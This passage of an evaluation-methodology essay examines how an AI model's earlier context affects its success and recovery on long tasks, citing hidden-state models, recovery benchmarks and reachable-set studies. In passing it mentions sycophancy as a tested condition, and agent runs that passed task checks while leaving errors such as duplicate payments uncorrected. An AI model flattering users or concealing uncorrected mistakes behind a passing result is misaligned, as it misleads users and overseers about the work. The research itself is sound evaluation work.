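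The method also makes assumptions that the data can't confirm. It assumes that runs are independent once the task is fixed, because shared faults would make their results agree more and push the estimate of k upwards. It also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, that the single-run curve is log-logistic, and that the choice of which tasks to rerun doesn't distort the comparison.

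Even if all of this holds, k describes progress within a task only if a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. Difficulty might grow faster than human working time. A model could also consistently solve the tasks it has the skills for and fail the others. Two runs would then both succeed almost as often as one, which would give a very high k even though no errors had accumulated.

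Zhao proposes testing the same task at several lengths. Researchers could take a long programming project, stop it after one, two or four stages, and run agents many times at each length. They could also start new agents from a correct version of the halfway point to see whether later stages are harder in themselves. If those agents did better on the second half than agents that had completed the first half correctly themselves, the longer history would be a likely cause. Zhao also suggests inserting errors to help measure self-conditioning and recovery separately from differences in difficulty.

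### A hidden state behind right and wrong answers

The clean and contaminated states above are invented, but researchers can estimate similar states from data. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) uses a hidden Markov model, which assumes that an unobserved state can change from one question to the next and that each state has its own probability of a correct answer.

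The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 long series of questions, keeping the earlier questions and answers in the context. One conversation with each model covered reading and yes-or-no questions, which the researchers call reasoning, and another covered programming. For Claude's reasoning answers they chose a model with three states:

| State | Chance of a correct answer | Chance of staying in the state |
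|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 97.8% |
| 2 | 16.2% | 93.9% |
| 3 | 66.0% | 95.2% |

The states are only statistical groupings of right and wrong answers, and the researchers don't identify them with anything inside Claude. Calling state 2 "confused" or "contaminated" would therefore go beyond the evidence. A series of hard questions could produce a low-accuracy state even if Claude answered each one in a new conversation.

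To test the model, the researchers fitted it to the first 70% of each series and used it to predict the rest. They scored the predictions by the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual answers, so a score closer to zero is better.

| Series | Independent answers | Three hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning | −72.43 | −72.22 |
| Claude, programming | −21.54 | −23.05 |
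| GPT-5.2, reasoning | −70.20 | −70.38 |
| GPT-5.2, programming | −25.63 | −25.36 |

Hidden states improved the predictions slightly in two cases and made them worse in the other two. For Claude's reasoning answers, the three-state model assigned the whole test series a probability only 1.24 times as high as the model with independent answers did.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues emphasise a different result, that hidden states made the reliability estimates more uncertain, and conclude that assuming independence can lead to overconfidence. But the extra uncertainty can come from fitting a more complicated model. Shuffling Claude's reasoning results, which destroys any effect of order, slightly widened the interval for its reliability, from 0.218 to 0.228. In simulated data with independent answers, the interval was 0.146 wide with hidden states and 0.026 without them.

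The researchers say their series of test questions is not direct evidence of how context accumulates in real use. Asking the same questions in separate conversations would show how much of the clustering comes from the questions themselves.

### States based on what an agent is doing

In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) use states that appear in an agent's record. Their software groups similar steps into types, such as planning, calling a tool, retrying or reading an error message. It then counts how often one type follows another and uses the counts to estimate transition probabilities. Two other states, success and failure, end the run.

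The simplest case has one type of step. If each step has a 6% chance of ending the run in success and a 4% chance of ending it in failure, an agent with no step limit succeeds in 60% of runs. With a limit of ten steps, its chance of success is 0.6 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or 39%. With several types of step, the same calculation uses a matrix. A developer could use it to estimate how much a larger step limit would help without running the agent again.

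These estimates are reliable only if the type of the current step captures everything in the history that affects what happens next. A retry after one failed command may have better prospects than a retry after twenty, but the model gives both the same chance of success. Tran-Truong and Le therefore check whether the type of the previous step also helps predict the next one. They also compare the predicted times to success with the recorded times.

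The first check, on the previous step, is important because the second, which compares success times, can miss dependence on history. In 15 simulated data sets where the next step depended on the previous two, the first check detected the dependence every time and the second never did. Neither check directly tests for effects from much further back, such as the number of errors in the whole run.

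The published tests used synthetic records, so they don't show whether real agents behave this way. Tran-Truong and Le fitted the model to half of the records for each of seven kinds of agent and predicted the other half. The predicted chance of success within a given number of steps was never off by more than about 5 percentage points. The researchers leave tests on real records from software and customer-service benchmarks to future work.

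Their model also allows a simple check for differences between tasks. If every run has the same chance of success, the chance that two independent runs on the same task both succeed is the square of that number. Suppose an agent always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest. It succeeds in 50% of single runs, but two runs on the same task also both succeed 50% of the time, not 25%. A gap like this shows that one set of transition probabilities doesn't describe every task, even if it predicts the average run well.

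## Whether a description of capabilities should include history

Benchmarks usually start each task with an empty history and report one success rate. That rate doesn't show how a model performs after something has gone wrong, and two models with the same rate can differ greatly in how often they recover. Good evidence supports reporting results from more than one starting point, but the case for also fitting an explicit model of how runs go wrong and recover is weaker.

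### What it means to have a capability

On one traditional philosophical account, a person can do whatever they would succeed at if they tried. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this idea to language models. They propose that a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at X. These conditions include the wording of the prompt, the sampling method and the other software around the network.

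"Trying" in this sense doesn't require intentions. Harding and Sharadin suggest counting an output as an attempt if it changes when something relevant to the task changes, and stays the same when something irrelevant does. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question, then asks for 23 + 34. The answer 57 is correct, but the model would also have given it for 24 + 34, so the correct answer is no evidence that the model can add.

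The definition requires success under only one set of conditions. Someone who can spot forged vases still has that ability in a badly lit room, and Harding and Sharadin likewise hold that failing under an unsuitable prompt doesn't show that a model lacks a capability. To compare two models fairly, they would test each under the conditions that suit it best.

### Which histories count as suitable

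By Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability, a history full of errors is a poor test condition, like bad lighting, and the failures it causes don't count against the capability. If a model copies a wrong answer planted in its context, changing the planted answer would change its output, but changing the question might not. If it doesn't, the output fails their test for trying to answer the question, and their evaluation procedure discards it. A model could therefore have a capability by this definition and rarely show it in long conversations.

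Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that people often want to know how frequently a model will do something in practice. They also describe narrower abilities specific to one deployment, which an evaluator tests by holding fixed whatever the deployment holds fixed. In a web chatbot, they expect only the prompting to vary, because users control nothing else. In a long agent run, however, the model writes much of the history itself. The suitable histories for testing a claim about that deployment are the ones its runs actually produce, including those with mistakes.

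History can also be treated as part of the task. "Add up these numbers" and "continue this sum, which contains an error" are then different tasks, and a model may be able to do one but not the other. Anyone describing capabilities this way has to specify the history, but doesn't have to decide whether a bad history removes an ability or only stops the model from showing it.

Most benchmark scores describe a model's capabilities without including history. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating anything that stays fixed in every evaluation as part of the model. By that rule, a benchmark that always begins with an empty history measures the model together with that empty history.

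### Two models with the same score

A hypothetical example shows what different descriptions of a model leave out. Suppose a run is either on course or off course at each step, and a task succeeds if the run ends on course. At each step, Model A has a 1% chance of going off course if it is on course, and a 1% chance of returning if it is off course. For Model B, these chances are 5% and 25%.

If g is the chance of going off course and r the chance of returning, a run that starts on course is still on course, or back on it, after n steps with probability

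r/(g + r) + g/(g + r) × (1 − g − r)ⁿ

For a run that starts off course, the probability is

r/(g + r) × [1 − (1 − g − r)ⁿ]

| Start | Length of task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| On course | 5 steps | 95% | 86% |
| On course | 20 steps | 83% | 83% |
| On course | 100 steps | 57% | 83% |
| Off course | 20 steps | 17% | 83% |

Both models score 83% on a benchmark of 20-step tasks that start with an empty history. This average is accurate, and someone who used the models only for such tasks would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

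Reporting performance for each kind of starting context distinguishes A from B, because A succeeds only 17% of the time after an error. If a tenth of the runs in some product start with an error in the context, perhaps because users paste in flawed work, A's success rate falls to 77% and B's stays at 83%.

A model of how a run changes state, which here consists of g and r, predicts every row of the table. It predicts that A is better for 5-step tasks and B for 100-step tasks, even if nobody has tested those lengths. The two 20-step scores aren't always enough to make such predictions. For example, B would also score 83% from both starts if it went off course on 10% of steps and had a 50% chance of returning, but its chance of being on course two steps after an error would be 70% instead of 42.5%. The model's predictions assume that g and r stay constant, and are less reliable if they don't.

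### Scores that depend on the starting context

Song, An and colleagues (2026), in *CreditAudit*, define a score that always depends on an "interaction protocol", which includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the required output format. If h is the mark for a response, from 0 to 1, a model's score on question x under protocol π is

c(x, π) = E[h | x, π]

where E means the average over the model's possible responses. They define capability as the average of c over both questions and reasonable protocols. An ordinary leaderboard uses only one protocol.

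Song and colleagues gave 13 models three multiple-choice tests under a range of system prompts, including one that asked for only the letter of the answer and another that asked the model to check its work carefully. The standard deviation of a model's overall score across prompts ranged from 0.63 to 2.63 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GLM-4.5 had similar averages, 67.3 and 66.8, but standard deviations of 2.63 and 1.51. No prompt was much harder than the rest for the models as a group, so the differences in stability seem specific to each model. Some of the spread would probably appear even if the prompt stayed the same, since responses also vary at random.

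Even the standard deviation of an overall score can hide variation when the score combines several tests. On MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, Flash-Lite's scores had a standard deviation of 11.1 points. If its other two scores had stayed constant, its overall score would have had a standard deviation of 3.7 points. The actual figure was lower, so the other scores must have tended to move in the opposite direction.

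These experiments varied the instructions but not the history. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, varied something closer to history, the answers to earlier parts of the same problem. They divided ten kinds of image and video problem into 46 smaller tasks, many of which depend on others. Putting several views of a scene in order, for example, may depend on first working out where the camera was. They then measured how often 12 models solved each dependent task in three conditions:

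- Natural capability is the success rate when the prompt supplies no earlier answers.
- Intrinsic capability is the success rate when it supplies correct ones.
- Resilience capability is the success rate when it supplies wrong ones.

| Kind of task | Natural | Intrinsic |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Spatial | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Temporal | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Cognitive | 0.41 | 0.72 |

Cognitive tasks had the lowest natural score, but correct earlier answers eliminated 54% of the errors on them, compared with about a quarter of those on spatial and temporal tasks. Hu and colleagues conclude that many apparent failures of reasoning begin as mistakes in earlier steps.

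The results with wrong answers complicate this conclusion. Randomly chosen wrong answers lowered every model's score on perception and spatial tasks, but raised the scores of 10 of the 12 models on cognitive tasks. A wrong answer can't repair an earlier mistake, so it probably helped by showing the model which questions to consider. Correct answers give the same hint, so the hint may explain some of the gap between natural and intrinsic scores. When a correct answer was a location, the researchers also marked it on the image, which they didn't do for wrong answers.

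### Reachable sets

Control theory studies which outcomes an operator can bring about from a system's current state. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) applies it to language models, treating the text so far as the state. The reachable set from a state contains every output the model would produce after some further input, excluding input that writes out the output. A model is controllable if every output is reachable from every starting text.

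Nobody can check every text, so Bhargava and colleagues also define a version that researchers can measure on a collection of starting texts, each paired with a desired output. A model is k-ε controllable on that collection if, for all but a fraction ε of the pairs, some input of at most k tokens makes it produce the desired output. For three models of the time, ten tokens were enough to make the model produce the real next token of a Wikipedia passage more than 97% of the time.

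Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues extend this to conversations in *GenCtrl* (2026). They measure one property of each reply, such as its formality, and look for values the model can reach from at least 90% of starting texts. In one experiment, they asked three small models for stories with a specified level of formality, then told them after each attempt whether the story was too formal or too informal. Without examples in the first request, no model could reach the full range of formality within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still couldn't. The models often overshot, even though the feedback included both the requested level and the level they had just produced.

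A reachable output may still be unlikely. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes meanings that a model can reach with small probability from those it is almost certain to reach. Harding and Sharadin give the extreme example of a program that picks every token at random. It could produce any text, but it has very few abilities because it does nothing reliably.

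A simple reachable set doesn't distinguish between Models A and B, since both can recover from an error. Adding a minimum probability and a time limit does distinguish them. If "reachable" means having at least a 50% chance after 20 steps, success is reachable from an error for B but not for A.

### The argument for including history

The argument for including history in a description of capabilities has four premises:

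1. History changes how often a model succeeds.
2. The size of this effect differs between models.
3. People use models with histories that tests omit.
4. An average score hides these differences.

Experiments that edit the history but leave the task unchanged support the claim that history affects whether a model succeeds. For example, models are less accurate at keeping a running sum when the history contains planted errors, and less accurate at maths problems after a wrong opening.

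History is already part of a model's input, so including it in a description of capabilities requires no new theory of how models work. It should still be described separately because the model writes much of it, so an evaluator can't choose it in advance like the prompts for a test. Two models given the same task soon have different contexts, and nobody can list the relevant inputs without knowing how each model behaves.

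Evaluators can account for history in two ways. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 mistakes that agents had made in ordinary tasks, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line, and had different models continue from just after each one. This fairly compares how models respond to the same situation, but most of the models were continuing from another model's history. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) instead had each agent resume from its own failures. That is closer to real use, but an agent whose mistakes are all hard to fix could look worse at recovery than one whose mistakes are easy to fix.

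Another objection is that the difficulty of the task may explain the apparent effect of history. This is a good objection to much of the evidence from ordinary logs. Wang and colleagues, who studied where errors enter long agent runs, cite figures for SWE-agent, a programming agent. With GPT-4, its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. The edits that failed at first may have been harder to make.

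Paired runs avoid this problem. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) gives an agent outdated information, or withholds information, at a fixed point in a task, then compares runs with and without a recovery step, such as refreshing the agent's view of its surroundings. Both runs start from the same state of the same task, so difficulty can't explain a consistent difference between them. The pairs also show when a recovery step does harm, which can't be seen from an overall success rate.

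### Differences between models

Models lose different amounts after an error, so a score from a clean start may not rank them correctly once an error has occurred. With correct earlier answers, the four strongest models that Hu and colleagues tested had almost the same scores on cognitive tasks, between 0.80 and 0.83. Without those answers, GPT-5.4 dropped by 0.24 and the Gemini models by 0.35 to 0.37. On perception tasks, GPT-5.4 dropped more than the Gemini models. Li and colleagues likewise found that models' rankings on whole requests didn't match their losses when users revealed the same requests in pieces.

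Dokme and colleagues found that models differed in the kind of recovery they made as well as how often they recovered. In 18 phone and banking cases with a known fix, they gave the models a description of the error and guidance on repairing it. GPT-6.1-sol completed 13 recoveries. Llama-3.3-70B corrected ten of the errors but completed no recoveries, which also required finishing the task, following the company's policy and telling the user about the mistake.

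Better training might eventually remove the effect of history, which would make extra measurements unnecessary. Some training methods already reduce the effect. However, the best model in *SecondChance*, published in November 2026, completed only 16% of recoveries without help. That figure is low partly because it includes errors that may have had no fix. Dokme and colleagues proved that 15 of the 129 errors could not be corrected with the available actions, and they couldn't settle the question for another 57.

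Some dependence on history should remain, because a model that ignored its history couldn't build on correct earlier work. To find out whether a future model performs as well after an error as it does from a clean start, evaluators would need to measure both scores.

### Histories that tests omit

Real requests often depend on earlier messages. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help choosing a light laptop for travel and later writes "Not that one." A test that used only the last message would contain no task. The paper examines how users spread a request over several messages, but it includes no comparison with the same prompts run without their history, so it doesn't show how much the history changed the answers.

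Tests that include a conversation normally supply all of it. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (2026) points out that this leaves out another common situation, in which software removes some of the history before sending the request. A model's score with a full transcript may not predict its performance after the deletion.

Evaluators can estimate a model's average success rate from a random sample of histories, even though there are far too many possible histories to test them all. The precision of the estimate depends on the size of the sample, not on the number of possible histories. If researchers draw 400 independent histories and run the model once on each, the standard error of its success rate is at most 2.5 percentage points.

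Cheng and colleagues derive a similar result for reachable sets. If an outcome has a probability of at least p, the chance that it never appears in m independent runs is at most (1 − p)ᵐ. With N possible outcomes, the chance of missing any outcome that likely is at most

N × (1 − p)ᵐ

When there are two possible outcomes, such as success and failure, 72 runs from the same starting text are enough to find, with 95% confidence, every outcome that has a probability of at least 5%. Each additional starting text requires another 72 runs.

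Sampling works poorly for rare histories. If a dangerous situation arises in one run out of 10,000, a sample of 400 runs will probably miss it, so evaluators have to construct such cases deliberately. Cheng and colleagues also stress that their guarantees apply only to the kinds of starting text and input that they sampled.

### What an average hides

A success rate can hide damage as well as differences between models. AppWorld is a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, including payment apps. When models continued after a mistake in AppWorld, 84 of their runs passed the task's original test, but 40 of those runs left the mistake in place. Some ended with a duplicate payment.

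Averaging over histories can also cancel out opposite effects. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), models played repeated games with a partner who sent messages. The difference between the effects of two standard messages on Gemma was 11.9 points after one kind of recent partner behaviour and −24.3 points after another. If the two histories were equally common, the average difference would be −6.2 points, which is smaller in size than either difference and opposite in sign to the first.

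All this supports reporting several scores, but it doesn't yet justify an explicit model of states. Such a model also assumes that a small number of states captures what matters in the history. The evidence for that assumption is mixed, since hidden states fitted to answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 improved predictions in only two of four series.

Recovery times also suggest that a two-state model is too simple. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents recovered unaided from a substantial share of their errors. The share differed between language models, but the median recovery took two steps for every one. A constant recovery rate of about 30% per step would give that median, but it would also leave fewer than one error in 1,000 after 20 steps, which is hard to reconcile with the many errors that agents never fix. Agents more likely fix some kinds of error quickly and others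 hardly ever, or become less likely to recover as they continue. Describing either pattern would require more states or a changing recovery rate.

A simpler model may therefore predict just as well as an explicit one, or better. *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models* (Kelly, 2026) argues for a separate level of explanation that treats generation as a path through regions that are easy or hard to leave. The paper proposes a test that compares how hard it is to push a model out of a mode of behaviour with how hard it is to push the model into it, but reports no results.

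Accounts based on next-token probabilities can also express this kind of asymmetry, although Kelly claims they can't. A model that easily goes off course and rarely returns has a high g and a low r, and both rates follow from its next-token probabilities and the responses of its environment. Kelly concedes that if the test fails to distinguish between the accounts, researchers should prefer the simpler ones. Likewise, a model with states should have to predict new runs better than a model without them.

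### When each description is enough

An average score is enough when the conditions of use match those of the test. This is often true of short tasks in a new conversation. It can also be true of long conversations if the evaluator has a representative sample of real histories and only needs to choose a model for that use. The ranking of models may change if the mix of histories changes.

Scores from different starting contexts are more useful when someone has to decide what to do with a history. A developer might want to know whether to restart a failed run or which model should take over from another. Comparing success rates with and without the history answers these questions directly and requires no assumption about hidden states.

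An explicit model is worth building when the question is about something nobody has tested. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* describes a company whose refund agent succeeds on 72% of test tasks. Its engineers want to know what would happen if they allowed the agent more steps or added a backup search tool. A model of how the agent moves between types of step can estimate the effect of either change, if the model passes checks on new data.

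A description that includes history can also show which improvement would help most. In an illustrative model by Wang and colleagues, a correct run has a 3% chance of an error at each step, and a run with an error has a 5% chance per step of failing permanently. If a run with an error also has a 5% chance per step of recovering, half of all errors end in failure. Raising the recovery rate to 45% reduces that share to one in ten.

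### A minimal report

A basic report on a model that will work on long tasks needs to include the model's score from a clean start, its score after a specified error, its recovery rate, and the results of repeated runs.

A report of a model's score from a clean start should also give the length of the tasks, because the ranking of Models A and B reverses between 5 steps and 100.

Scores with and without an earlier error should come from the same tasks. A good way to do this is to stop each run halfway, prepare one correct and one incorrect version of its history, and have the model continue from both. The report should describe the error, including whether it appears in the model's own words, whether it changed any files or databases, and whether a fix exists. These details matter because no single number captures the effect of history. In tests by Simhi and colleagues, for example, the effect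 was smaller for wrong answers than for refusals and sycophancy.

The recovery rate is the share of runs that get back on course within a stated number of steps. Measuring it requires something evaluators can check at each step, such as whether a total is right or a payment has gone to the right person. *Recoverability Has a Law* (2026) proposes a general formula for predicting recovery, but for now measuring the rate at several step limits is safer.

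Evaluators should also check whether a correction lasts. When Dokme and colleagues gave open models repair guidance in one set of tasks, the models corrected the error in 57 runs but later undid the correction in ten of them. Evaluators should score task success separately, since a model can complete the task without correcting the error, or correct the error and still fail.

Repeated runs show whether a model succeeds consistently. Dokme and colleagues ran each combination of model, mistake and level of help only once, so their results can't distinguish a model that always fixes a particular error from one that fixes it half the time and happened to succeed. Running 100 tasks four times with each of two versions of the history would take 800 runs per model. Repeating the same tasks makes the result for each task more precise, but only a wider range of tasks can show whether the results apply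 elsewhere.
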